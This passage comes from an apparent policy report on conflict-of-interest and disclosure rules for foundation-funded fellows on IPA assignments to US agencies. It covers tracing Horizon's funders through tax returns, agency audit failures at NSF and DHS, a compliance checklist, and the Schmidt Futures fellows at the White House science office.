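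If a foundation's grant covers all of a fellow's salary, the fellow cannot meet the test's second and third conditions, so the one-year limit applies only if the job itself is a senior one. A senior fellow in Horizon's rapid response programme, on $250,000 or more, could therefore be free to lobby the host office as soon as the placement ended, if the fellow was on a detail in an ordinary job and the agency contributed little to the salary. The same person could have to wait a year if the agency had paid most of it. This difference is defensible if the aim is to identify senior jobs, but the fellow with outside funding may have just as much influence over former colleagues.

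The statute's wording also leaves some doubt. In 2000 it referred to the rate of pay for a position. A later amendment changed this to a position for which "that person is paid" at or above the threshold, which could be read to include B's $260,000 whoever pays it. OGE evidently did not read it that way, because Cusick listed the three further conditions after the change. A fellow whose status is unclear should still ask the host agency's ethics official for written advice. Relying on that advice in good faith does not rule out prosecution, but the Justice Department may take it into account.

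Congress was stricter with people on loan from companies under the separate exchange programme in chapter 37 of title 5, who count as senior at any salary. Fellow C, as a direct hire, would normally be senior only if C's federal basic pay, which does not include C's stock, reached the threshold.

### When the host agency hires the fellow permanently

If the Commerce Department hires Fellow A permanently, A becomes a federal employee for all purposes and the IPA assignment ends. The nonprofit may no longer pay A for government work, so its final salary payment should cover only the period before the change. The department's supplemental ethics rules apply to A whether or not they mention detailees. Sections 203 and 205 still prevent A from representing the nonprofit.

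A should resign from the nonprofit rather than take leave, or section 208 will still impute the nonprofit's financial interests to A. The IPA agreement usually promises that the employee can return to their old job, which would have the same effect, so A and the nonprofit need to cancel that promise.

During the year in which A has a covered relationship with the nonprofit, A can keep drafting the export rule but should not help decide whether the department takes another fellow from the nonprofit. The relationship could last longer if A stays active in the organisation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, being active includes acting as a spokesperson, chairing a committee or, in some cases, spending significant time promoting particular programmes. Giving money is not enough by itself. A former fellow who helps run the sponsor's recruitment could therefore have a covered relationship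 with it for as long as that work continues.

A large farewell payment is best avoided because it could trigger the two-year recusal. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), that rule covered special payments worth more than $10,000. OGE wrote it for people arriving from outside, and it is unclear how it applies to someone who has already spent a year in the agency as a detailee.

Taking the permanent job also affects when the limits in section 207 begin. If there is no break in government service, A is not yet a former employee, and the two-year limit will start only when A leaves government. The one-year limit starts when someone leaves a senior position, even for another federal job. If B had been senior during the detail and then took a less senior permanent post, B's year would start immediately and could run out while B was still in government. The lifetime ban has no end date, so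 if B returned to the research centre ten years later, B still could not represent the centre on a still-active contract that B had worked on as a fellow.

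## Step five: find out and disclose who pays

A fellow's pay can pass through three or four organisations, each of which files different paperwork. To learn whether a funder has a stake in the fellow's work, an ethics official needs to know who the sponsor is, who funds it and what those funders own, but no single document contains all of this.

| Document | Who can see it | When it names the funder |
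|---|---|---|
| Public report (OGE Form 278e) | Anyone who asks the agency | If the funder pays the fellow directly |
| Confidential report (OGE Form 450) | The agency's ethics reviewers | If the funder pays the fellow directly |
| IPA agreement | The parties, and anyone who obtains it from the agency | If the parties chose to include it |
| Sponsor's tax return (Form 990) | Anyone | Almost never, because the public copy can omit donors' names |
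| Private foundation's tax return (Form 990-PF) | Anyone | Always, with each grant and its recipient |
| Funder's grants database | Anyone, if the funder publishes one | Always, and sometimes with the fellows' names |

### What the fellow has to report

Senior officials file a public report of their finances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports*, the public can get most of these reports from the agency where the official works. Less senior officials whose duties could affect private interests file Form 450 instead, which the agency keeps confidential even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act.

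A detailee's position determines which form applies. If the detailee fills an established post whose holder files publicly, and expects to serve more than 60 days in the calendar year, the detailee must file publicly too. But many detailees have no established post. A year after Congress extended the disclosure law to detailees, the Office of Government Ethics' *Application of the Financial Disclosure Requirements to Detailees* (2002) concluded that someone with "ad hoc, unclassified duties" that exist only for the assignment does not have to file a public report.

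OGE based this on a 1977 Senate committee report, which treated the lowest pay for a position as the measure of its responsibility. An ad hoc assignment has no federal pay rate, and the detailee's outside salary is a poor substitute because, as Cusick pointed out, it is often higher than what the government pays for similar work. An agency can still ask OGE to decide that a particular assignment is equal to a post whose holder files publicly.

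The reasoning makes sense for pay, but it exempts some influential people. Fellow B could lead a research programme without filing a public report. The agency also decides whether to create a formal position or give the fellow a set of ad hoc duties, and that choice can determine whether the public gets a report.

The agency can require Form 450 from a detailee who does not file publicly. Under the regulations, the form is meant for people who exercise significant judgement over contracts, grants, regulation or other decisions with a direct and substantial economic effect on outside organisations. Fellow A's work on chip export rules probably qualifies. Fellow C, as a regular employee below the senior ranks, would probably file the same form and list the AI company's stock on it. Because the form is confidential, the ethics official would know about the stock but a reporter would not.

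Neither form has a place to list the employer's donors. Filers report their own assets, sources of income, debts, outside positions, and arrangements with past or future employers, and some information about their families. New public filers must also name those who paid more than $5,000 a year for their services, which can include clients they served through a firm. A foundation that funds a fellow's employer is not the fellow's client, so Fellow A would list the nonprofit but could complete the form honestly without mentioning the funder or its shares in an AI company.

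A fellow's disclosure form names the funder only if the funder pays the fellow directly. When Open Philanthropy recruited its first fellows in 2021, it planned to pay some directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host wanted. Among fellows who filed a disclosure form, those paid directly would have had to report the grant, while the others would have reported only the intermediary. Direct payment is riskier under section 209, so a sponsor that chooses the safer route keeps the funder's name off the form.

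### What the host agency has on file

The IPA agreement shows how the agency and the sponsor divide the cost, but OPM does not require the agreement to identify who funds the sponsor's share. An agency that wants the funder's name has to ask for it, and can write the answer into the agreement.

No general rule requires agencies to publish these agreements. A reporter usually has to request one under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency may black out personal details, such as the fellow's outside salary. The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but many take much longer, and a request can easily outlast a twelve-month placement. If the fellow comes from a public university, the university's copy may be available sooner under state law, but a private nonprofit doesn't have to release its copy.

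It helps to ask for more than the agreement, because the agency may also hold amendments, the papers it used to certify the sponsor, and emails about who would pay. If the agency granted a section 208 waiver, it must release a copy on request, though it can withhold confidential parts. Members of Congress can also write to the agency, as Senator Chuck Grassley did when he sought records on the Schmidt-funded fellows.

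The requester also has to know which agency to ask. OPM has no reliable count of people on IPA assignments and no public list of their names and sponsors, so most searches begin with a sponsor's announcement or a fellow's online profile.

### What the sponsor's tax return shows

Most sponsors are public charities, which file a Form 990 each year. Anyone can read the return, but federal law lets these charities remove donors' names and addresses from the public copy. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still receives them.

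Horizon's return for 2022, reproduced by the data site Civic Intelligence, reports $11,937,990 in contributions and has the word "RESTRICTED" in every field of the donor schedule. Another schedule nevertheless gives the main donor away. To show that it has broad public support, a charity must calculate how much of its money came from large donors. For each of these, it counts only the part above 2 percent of total support, which for Horizon was $238,760. Horizon reported an excess of $11,599,230. A single donor who gave $11,837,990 would produce exactly that figure:

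$11,837,990 − $238,760 = $11,599,230

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, reported giving Horizon this amount. The remaining $100,000 matches a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Good Ventures therefore provided 99 percent of Horizon's income that year. The calculation works only because Horizon had two donors in 2022, and it would reveal much less about a sponsor with twenty.

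A sponsor's return also lists its board, which can reveal ties that donor names would not. Helen Toner, who was then also on OpenAI's board, appears as Horizon's secretary in 2022. Cause IQ, another service that compiles nonprofit data, lists Michael Kratsios as a board member. He has since become director of the White House science office. Returns also name some highly paid staff. Grantable, which sells fundraising software, reproduces a list from Horizon's 2024 return that includes a fellow who earned $120,956. This is evidence that Horizon employed at least one fellow itself. According to Horizon's 2022 return, its financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy are available on request.

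Sponsors can also name their donors voluntarily. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its other supporters. A June 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs describes Horizon's supporters only as foundations and individuals, and reports that Horizon takes no money from governments or companies. That policy apparently still allows donations from the founder of an AI company.

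### What the funder publishes

Private foundations must disclose more than public charities. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 lists every organisation it paid, with the amount and purpose of each grant. It confirms the $11,837,990 for Horizon, listed as "general support". It also has four entries, totalling about $540,000, for fellowships at the Federation of American Scientists.

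Some entries show government placements that few people would think to look for. Good Ventures gave $772,645 to the International Rescue Committee, an aid charity, to support a position in the chief economist's office at the US Agency for International Development. A reporter could read the charity's own tax return without learning who paid for that position.

A foundation's return is also the best public source on what a funder owns. Good Ventures reported assets of $5.9 billion, including $2.4 billion in corporate stock, and foundations must attach a schedule of their stock. An official checking Fellow A's funder could search that schedule for shares in AI companies. But Good Ventures also had $2.3 billion in "other" investments, a category that can include stakes in private funds. The return would not normally show what those funds hold, and it does not cover the donors' personal investments.

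These records appear late. Horizon recorded the Good Ventures grant in 2022, but Cause IQ did not add it to Horizon's profile until August 2024. By then, a fellow supported by the grant in 2023 could have finished a year in government.

A grants database can be quicker and more specific. Open Philanthropy published an entry for its $2,869,940 grant in January 2022 that lists all 15 fellows in the first cohort and their hosts. Three went to executive agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Department's policy office, and the Department of Health and Human Services. The total includes other programme costs, so it does not show what each fellow earned. The entry is still the clearest of these records because it links each fellow to a funder and a host on one page.

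Once Horizon was an independent nonprofit, the funder had less control over the programme, but that connection also became harder to see. Good Ventures reported the 2022 launch grant in its return as a single sum for general support, without naming any fellows or agencies.

Anyone searching these records needs several names. Good Ventures often paid the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so the tax records may name only Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so older grants, articles and disclosure forms use the old name. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund is a separate organisation and files its own tax returns.

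### How much of Horizon's money has a named donor

Tax returns name the organisations a charity or foundation funds, but usually not a charity's donors. Anyone who wants to know who funds a sponsor therefore has to search other organisations' returns for the sponsor's name. Companies such as Grantable automate this search. Grantable found 13 grants to Horizon from 11 grantmakers for 2022 to 2024, worth $30.1 million in total.

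Much of that money came through donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsoring charity legally owns the money and makes the grant, so its name appears in the records. Five of the 11 grantmakers run such funds.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11,837,990 | 39.4% |
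| Four other named foundations and funds | $450,000 | 1.5% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 25.0% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 21.5% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 11.3% |
| Daffy and Morgan Stanley's charitable fund | $305,000 | 1.0% |
| Giving What We Can, which passes on donations | $104,741 | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **$30,074,910** | **100%** |

The five fund sponsors account for $17.7 million, or 59 percent. The grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is the least certain part of that sum, because the foundation runs donor-advised funds but also makes grants of its own. Without that grant, the share falls to 37 percent.

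The descriptions of these grants are little help. National Philanthropic Trust's $7.5 million is labelled "health", and the Silicon Valley grant "education". The Lonsdale fund that The Chronicle of Philanthropy named does not appear in Grantable's list. If it is a donor-advised fund, as its name suggests, its gift would be recorded under the sponsoring charity's name.

Grantable's total cannot be exactly right for those three years. Horizon reported contributions of $11.9 million in 2022 and $3.9 million in 2023, and it probably received another $12.6 million in 2024, judging by its revenue less investment income. The total is $28.4 million, about $1.6 million less than Grantable's figure. The Silicon Valley grant is the most obvious problem. Grantable dates it to 2022, but two other donors account for all of Horizon's contributions that year. The full grant cannot have arrived in 2023 either,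 because it is larger than everything Horizon received that year. Some of the money may have arrived after 2024, since grantmakers' financial years differ from Horizon's, or an entry may be wrong.

The result is similar with Horizon's own totals. Named foundations and funds gave about $12.3 million of the $28.4 million, which leaves 57 percent without a named original donor. The records account for every dollar in 2022, but for 2023 and 2024 together, the named foundations in Grantable's list gave only $350,000 of roughly $16.5 million, or 2 percent. The public can't tell whether the rest came from new supporters or from earlier ones giving through a different route.

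Horizon may well know who the donors are, so asking it may be the quickest way to identify them. Donors can usually choose whether a donor-advised fund gives their name to the recipient, and a charity that receives $7.5 million has strong reason to find out who gave the money.

### When a sponsor pays another sponsor

Horizon also makes grants to other fellowship organisations. Cause IQ lists fellowship grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. It also lists $150,000 in general support for AAAS. Impala, another data service, puts the three at 44, 19 and 12 percent of Horizon's grants, which implies a total of about $1.2 million. That fits Grantable's figures, but all these services use the same returns, so their agreement does not rule out a mistake in the filings.

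Most of the onward grant money went out in 2023. Grantable reports that Horizon's grants fell by 86.5 percent in 2024, to about $147,000, which implies that they were close to $1.1 million in 2023, or about a quarter of Horizon's spending that year.

They could still add a layer between a funder and a fellow. If Good Ventures' money went to Horizon, then to the Federation, and then to a fellow, the fellow's disclosure form would list only the Federation. The public copy of the Federation's return could leave out Horizon. Horizon's return would list the Federation, and Good Ventures' return would list Horizon, but neither would identify the fellow.

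The label "fellowship grant" doesn't show whether Horizon paid the Federation to employ fellows whom Horizon had selected or supported the Federation's own programme. An ethics official needs to know which, because section 208 imputes to the fellow the interests of the organisation that employs them. The official should ask who issues the fellow's pay cheques and who chose the fellow.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

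During the 2023 dispute, former congressman David Skaggs called for full disclosure, which could take several forms. The least demanding is a list of funders on the sponsor's website. The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, publishes one every month. It covers every funder with an active contribution of at least $10,000 and gives the amount, the dates and the department that receives the money. Donors can opt out of being named, but the center only takes money from donors whose identity it knows. A fellowship sponsor could use the same format and add a column for the cohort each grant supports.

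Another option is to add a line to the IPA agreement in which the sponsor names anyone who provided more than, say, 10 percent of its income or of the fellow's pay. If the money came through a donor-advised fund, the sponsor would name the original donor if it knew who that was. OPM could include this line in its minimum contents for the agreements, or an agency could require it on its own. A question on Form 450 would be less effective, because many fellows do not know who funds their sponsor. The most ambitious version is a public, government-wide list of fellows, sponsors and major funders.

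The strongest objection to disclosure is donor privacy. People give anonymously for reasons such as modesty or avoiding further requests for money, but some fear retaliation. A donor to AI policy work might reasonably worry about an administration that dislikes the donor's views. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their donor lists, even though the state was supposed to keep them confidential. The Court found that the rule demanded much more information than the state needed. A rule limited to large funders of organisations that choose to lend staff to the government would be easier to defend, but a sponsor could still challenge it.

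A high enough threshold weakens the objection that disclosure is too costly. A university could not list every alumnus who gave $50, but few organisations have more than a handful of donors who each provide a tenth of their income. Pooled money, like that behind the Federation of American Scientists' Impact Fellows, is harder to handle, but the sponsor could name the largest contributors to the pool. A government-wide list would also require agencies to report data that OPM has so far declined to collect.

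Some funders might also stop giving, and some nonprofits might stop lending staff. Agencies would then lose people they have trouble hiring in other ways. Open Philanthropy's 2022 entry is evidence that at least one large funder could accept being named next to its fellows, but a funder that volunteers to be named may not be typical. The donors most likely to leave are those who now use donor-advised funds to stay anonymous, and such funds may provide most of Horizon's recent income.

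Another argument for not telling fellows who funds them is that they can't do favours for a funder they can't identify. This works for small donors, but it is unrealistic when one foundation dominates a field and everyone in it knows that the foundation pays for most of the jobs.

Confidential disclosure to the host agency is the best place to start. The ethics official would learn the major funders' names and could check what they own before the agency assigns the fellow to a sensitive rule, while donors would keep most of their privacy. For Fellow A, one line in the IPA agreement would be enough to prompt a search for the funder's shares in the AI company. Confidential disclosure would not help reporters, though, and the public would have to trust the agency to act on it. Sponsors can reduce that problem by publishing the names of all funders who agree to be named and the total amount given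 by the rest.

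## How agencies and sponsors run the safeguards, and where they have failed

Conflict-of-interest rules only work if agency staff do routine jobs on time, such as reading disclosure forms and keeping grant applications away from people with a conflict. Auditors have examined how well several agencies do this for people on IPA assignments. The fullest record is from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which relies heavily on visiting scientists to choose the research it funds. The audits mostly concern scientists whose employers wanted federal money, rather than AI fellows paid by foundations, so they are better evidence of whether agencies follow their own procedures than of how often fellows have conflicts.

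### Before the fellow starts

An agency should look for conflicts before it signs the IPA agreement, while it can still change the job or turn the candidate down. The four agencies that GAO examined in 2022 first checked that the organisation and the candidate were eligible, then looked at the candidate's qualifications, background and finances. NASA's ethics lawyers read each participant's financial disclosure report. DARPA made the home organisation confirm the candidate's start date on official letterhead.

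The Energy Department's procedure is a good model. Incoming detailees file a disclosure report before the department approves the agreement, every year after that, and before any extension. They also sign a Conflict of Interest Certification covering financial conflicts, outside jobs, representing others before the government, political activity and the limits that apply after the assignment. A signature makes it hard to plead ignorance later, but it doesn't identify the contracts or companies the person must avoid. The department's summary doesn't list the funding of the detailee's employer among the topics covered, so an official using the procedure for Fellow A would have to add a question about it.

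Agencies also tend to accept what the home organisation tells them without checking it. For its *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023), the NSF Office of Inspector General asked home institutions for records on 25 of the 150 assignments that began in 2018 and 2019. One assignment, to an executive post, was invalid. The candidate's employer had not joined the IPA programme, so the candidate took an unpaid position at an institution that had. That position started and ended on the same days as the NSF assignment.

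The second institution told NSF on a form that it was making the appointment "to enable" the assignment. Even so, the candidate and a senior official at the institution both reported a salary of $250,000, the figure NSF's leadership had negotiated with the candidate. NSF did not check the reported salary. Federal prosecutors declined the case.

The auditors did not choose their sample of 25 assignments at random, so the one invalid assignment does not give a reliable error rate. The case is still relevant to fellowship sponsors, because a careless sponsor might also end up creating a job that exists only to make a placement possible. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2022) describes a similar case, possibly the same one, in which a senior manager had not worked at her home institution for the required 90 days. The institution had disclosed this before she started.

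No single office at NSF could see the whole vetting process. NSF accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, but its Office of Inspector General lists two as still open, including one on coordination between offices.

### Ethics training and the disclosure form

New federal staff generally have three months to complete their first ethics training. The General Services Administration briefs IPA assignees before they join and again when they arrive. A case in the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) illustrates why early training is worthwhile.

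A scientist came to NSF in March 2012 to help run a grant programme. Her employer had worried that her new job would stop it from getting NSF money. NSF's chief ethics official explained that the employer could still apply, but she could not review its proposals. Although everyone involved therefore knew about the conflict, nobody wrote a plan for handling it.

She put off the ethics course until 31 December, the last permitted day, and then took a less detailed online version meant for established staff. Her disclosure form was due in April 2012. She still had not filed it by February 2013, although the filing system sent a reminder every other day. The form she finally submitted was blank.

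Meanwhile she had recommended funding for a project that she had supported in a letter while at her home institution, and whose leaders had recently collaborated with her. She told investigators that she had not read the proposal. Her predecessor, another visiting scientist, had promised the money before he left, and a colleague had written the justification and put her name on it. The official record named neither of them, so nobody could have checked whether they had conflicts too.

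The scientist said that she had been clearing a backlog in a troubled programme and did not think the form would reveal anything relevant. Her excuse is believable, and fellows joining short-staffed AI offices could easily give the same one. The inspector general proposed taking people off grant work until they complied. NSF's ethics staff discussed possible penalties with colleagues in January 2016, but auditors had found no further action when the NSF Office of Inspector General published *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017).

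Compliance improved anyway, at least according to NSF's own records. In 2015, detailees filed 57 of 233 disclosure reports late, compared with 11 of 194 in 2016. But of the 76 programme officers whose training dates the auditors could establish, 17 missed the 90-day deadline, some by several months.

### Recusals and the person who screens the work

A useful recusal is a short memo that lists the organisations and matters the fellow must avoid and names a colleague, often called a screener, who intercepts work on those matters and gives it to someone else. The Department of Homeland Security introduced such a memo in 2005, while GAO was investigating how the department's research directorate handled conflicts of interest.

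The investigation led to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005). Of the 16 managers who ran the directorate's research portfolios, seven were on IPA assignments, and five of those seven came from national laboratories, which contractors run for the Energy Department. In fiscal year 2004 the national laboratories received about $175 million, or 23 percent, of the directorate's $761 million in research project funding. The managers led teams that chose which office would carry out each project. One office generally used the laboratories and another generally used private companies, so the choice influenced who got the money.

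GAO could not determine whether the managers had taken part in decisions that affected their own laboratories. The directorate had no set procedure and could produce no minutes. One manager joined all the discussions, while another stepped in only when the rest of the team disagreed. A third claimed to have stayed out of decisions involving their own laboratory, but had attended and "facilitated" the meetings. Officials argued that the teams only made recommendations, but section 208 covers recommendations as well as decisions.

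All seven managers had signed agreements acknowledging the conflict-of-interest laws, and a 2004 memo had reminded them to stay out of matters involving their home institutions. But without records, GAO could not determine whether they had complied. Honest managers therefore have as much reason as auditors to want minutes kept.

According to the web page for GAO's *Homeland Security*, the department then dropped its plan to seek section 208 waivers for at least six detailees, because each person's interest in their home institution made up a substantial part of their wealth. Instead, in the summer of 2006, it reviewed every assignment to make sure that no detailee was managing funds or setting requirements for work the home institution might carry out. This remedy was blunt and probably deprived the department of some of the expertise it had recruited these people for. But it was safer than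 a recusal memo because it did not rely on each person to notice every conflict.

An Air Force ethics opinion shows how ordinary technical work can create a conflict. It concerned a Dr. Bravo, who came from a research centre affiliated with Texas A&M University to direct an Air Force medical research office. The office was developing a portable diagnostic system, and the centre had an Air Force contract to study the system's feasibility. The Air Force saw little problem with Bravo providing training, since this would not directly benefit the centre. Technical advice was riskier because staff might treat a director's advice as an order. The opinion advised Bravo to avoid the project until Bravo and the lawyers had clearly agreed on what was allowed.

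In the other case, an employee of a federal laboratory on assignment to the Office of the Secretary of Defense violated section 208 through conversations, technical exchanges and related procurement activities with that laboratory. He had to end all programme dealings with it and get training and legal advice, and the laboratory had to report the conflict to the inspector general. Agencies often bring in detailees because they know the field and the people in it, so he may well have thought he was just doing his job.

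### Checks during the assignment

A recusal can go out of date when the sponsor wins a new contract or the fellow starts looking for another job. None of the four agencies GAO examined in 2022 gave detailees the formal performance evaluations that permanent staff get, so agencies may have no obvious occasion to review a recusal. The Energy Department creates one by requiring a disclosure report every year and another before an extension.

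Someone should also check which files the fellow can open. The 2017 NSF audit covered the whole agency when people on IPA assignments headed five of its seven research directorates. NSF's grant system displayed a warning when someone opened the file of a conflicted colleague, or their own, but users could click past it. Auditors asked three detailees to try this with awards they had a connection to, and all of them got in, though they were visibly uncomfortable. One of them, a division director, could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal. The system would also have let a conflicted official recommend funding.

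The auditors found no sign that anyone had abused this access. NSF refused to change the software, arguing that the risk was very low and the cost would outweigh the benefit. The NSF Office of Inspector General replied that NSF could at least ensure it never assigned staff proposals on which they had a conflict, which would not need expensive software. That seems right, because although the detailees' discomfort suggests that most people respect the warning, the 2012 case shows that an agency can't count on it.

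Whoever investigates a problem found by a check needs to know what the problem is. NSF reviewed the 2012 scientist's decisions twice. Her supervisor, who had openly defended her, arranged the first review and told his managers that the independent reviewer had found no bias. In fact, the reviewer had not yet reported and was worried about bias. NSF later proposed to dismiss the supervisor, who retired. For the second review, senior officials chose someone from outside the directorate but deliberately did not tell her about the conflict, so as not to influence her. This reviewer concluded that the awards complied with NSF's procedures. When investigators told her about the conflict, she withdrew that conclusion and said she would not have funded the project.

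A fellow's rank can also weaken these checks, since staff may hesitate to challenge someone who rates their work. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) counted 27 people from outside institutions in supervisory posts in October 2024, with 197 direct reports. NSF was still letting them rate and discipline staff more than two years after OPM's guidance ruled this out. OPM repeated its guidance to NSF in September 2024, but over the next three months NSF advertised two more supervisory jobs that outsiders could fill. NSF has since agreed to comply.

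Other audits were more favourable. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2013 that DARPA's ethics programme met federal standards, and that the staff it selected for review had proper training and followed the rules. A later audit by the same office looked at 950 senior officials, more than a third of whom had reported financial interests related to large defence contractors. It found that ethics officials had handled the reported conflicts appropriately, but it covered senior officials in general and only the conflicts they had reported.

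Some agencies may not know whom to check. In *EPA Needs to Strengthen Controls Over Required Documentation and Tracking* (2020), the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had no reliable system for tracking its employees on IPA assignments. The office looked only at staff the EPA had sent out, so the EPA's records on incoming detailees could be better or worse.

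### The exit letter

Many agencies give departing detailees a letter explaining which restrictions still apply to them. The most useful letters list the contracts, licences and lawsuits the person worked on, because the lifetime ban depends on these and people forget them. The sponsor should get a copy too, since it will decide who contacts the agency in future.

NSF requires an exit interview. For a year after they leave, its own rules also bar former staff of any rank from negotiating with NSF about their proposals, so a substitute has to negotiate for them. In 2017 auditors looked for the exit paperwork of 25 people and found it for 19. They also checked 11 awards to people who had left within the past year, and two had no named substitute.

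The safeguards also failed at this stage in the 2012 scientist's case. Soon after she went home, her institution applied for $14 million for a project she would lead. NSF's system should have warned staff not to discuss the application with her, but about a month after she left, someone, apparently inside NSF, had created a second identification number for her that did not carry the warning. Investigators could not find out who. The institution had named a substitute negotiator, but she discussed the application with NSF staff anyway.

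### What sponsors promise

Sponsors have their own safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists says a firewall separates its funders from its placements, and Horizon says the host office directs its fellows' work. These promises address influence but not a funder's shareholdings.

Outsiders can check some of this from tax returns and IPA agreements, but they normally can't see the grant agreement, the sponsor's reports to the funder, or conversations between the funder and the fellow. Because the Federation pools its funding, any one donor is less likely to control a placement, but the firewall is also harder to test.

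A funder may know who the fellows are and where they work even when a sponsor's firewall works as described, as Open Philanthropy did with Horizon's first cohort. Nobody routinely audits these firewalls the way inspectors general audit agencies. A sponsor could make its firewall easier to trust by publishing what contact its funders have with candidates and fellows, and by letting the host agency's ethics official read the grant agreement.

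### A checklist, filled in for Fellow A

The entries for Fellow A assume that the nonprofit's papers are in order, that A owns no AI shares, and that the funder's stake in the AI company is small.

| Check | Warning sign | Fellow A |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the sponsor and the fellow are eligible | The job is unpaid, or starts and ends with the placement | Payroll records show more than 90 days in a continuing job |
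| Read the disclosure form before signing the agreement | The form is late or blank | A has filed Form 450 and lists no AI shares |
| Ask who funds the sponsor and what they own | The sponsor won't say, or the grant depends on policy results | The largest funder owns AI shares; its grant is for general support |
| Get a signed conflict certification | Nobody has listed the actual conflicts | A has signed, and attached a note on the nonprofit and its funder |
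| Train the fellow before substantive work begins | The fellow is too busy | A finishes training before seeing the draft export rule |
| Write the recusal | The fellow still attends or "facilitates" the meetings | A takes no official part in the nonprofit's dealings with Commerce |
| Name a screener | The screener reports to the fellow | A permanent deputy director sorts A's incoming work |
| Decide what to do about the funder's interests | Nobody has asked | A raises the shares under the catch-all clause; a permanent official reviews A's drafts |
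| Limit the fellow's authority | The fellow rates or disciplines federal staff | A sets deadlines but rates nobody |
| Control files and keep records | The record omits people who shaped the decision | A can't open the AI company's licence files; the drafting record names each contributor |
| Check again at six months and before any extension | The fellow is job-hunting among affected organisations | If A applies to the funder, A stops work on the rule |
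| Send an exit letter | The letter only restates the general rules | The letter lists each licence and lawsuit A worked on; the nonprofit gets a copy |

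## The Schmidt-funded fellows in the White House science office

On 28 March 2022, Politico's Alex Thompson reported that Eric Schmidt's philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies, including AI policy, and Schmidt had invested in several AI companies. Thompson also reported that more than a dozen of the office's 140 staff had been associates of Schmidt. The watchdog group Protect the Public's Trust quoted this part of the report in *Complaint* (2022), its lawsuit for the office's records.

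OSTP has depended on borrowed staff for decades. Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a briefing for Congress, found that the office's budget covered 26 full-time positions in fiscal year 2022, while its staff list that October had 136 names. In February 2020, under President Trump, 43 of the office's 71 staff were already civil servants on loan from other agencies, IPA assignees or fellows.

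### Whom Schmidt Futures paid

One of the two was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In August 2021 Elaine Ho, OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote in an internal email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. He would join OSTP as a "Day One" fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, which Ho had already contacted. In a letter to OSTP's director that recounts Politico's reporting, Senator Chuck Grassley said the fellowship lasted six weeks and ended when Aidinoff became acting chief of staff (Grassley 2023). He also found it unclear why the Energy Department was finding money for a fellow at another agency.

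Tom Kalil, Schmidt Futures' chief innovation officer, had been OSTP's deputy director for policy under President Obama. He returned to OSTP as an unpaid consultant for four months while remaining on Schmidt's payroll, and left after people raised ethics concerns, according to Legal Newsline. His arrangement did not involve the Federation.

OSTP's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures, according to *Playing Both Sides*, which Winters (2022) wrote for the privacy group EPIC. Two more officials kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. Eric Lander, OSTP's director at the time, had previously led the institute.

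### Rachel Wallace's objections

Rachel Wallace, a civil servant for 21 years, was OSTP's general counsel. In internal emails that Politico obtained, she described "significant" ethical concerns about the overlap between Schmidt's financial interests and the office's work. She and her legal team regularly flagged possible conflicts. Lander later demoted her to deputy counsel. Wallace called the demotion retaliation, which Lander denied. A White House investigation found the reassignment appropriate.

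The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed a complaint on behalf of Wallace and several unnamed colleagues on 10 March 2022, 18 days before Politico's report. The complaint went to congressional committees and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees. Most of the allegations concerned bullying and retaliation, and at least 15 people had reported abuse, according to *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office* (Pager, 2022). The watchdog Tech Transparency Project's report *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus* describes the complaint as stemming from Schmidt Futures' possible conflicts of interest, which were only part of it.

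In the complaint, Wallace alleged that Lander had let staff take outside funding after she warned that this violated ethics rules. She also alleged that he had made hiring and management decisions before the Senate confirmed him, when he was legally only a consultant.

Lander had resigned in February after White House investigators found credible evidence that he had bullied staff. Wallace stayed, and OSTP (2023) listed her that October as deputy general counsel and chief operating officer, so she had not regained her old post.

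### Why the money went through the Federation

Schmidt Futures calls itself a philanthropic initiative, but a Delaware limited liability company operates it, and companies cannot lend staff under the IPA. Kalil pointed out this restriction in a 2019 podcast interview, where he also called the IPA programme "very underappreciated". The Federation is a nonprofit, so it could sponsor fellows. In 2021 it opened the Talent Hub as part of its Day One Project, a policy programme meant to help the incoming administration. Schmidt Futures contributed to the hub, which supported the fellows.

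This was not necessarily a way around the law, unless the Federation had only passed on Schmidt's money to people he had picked.

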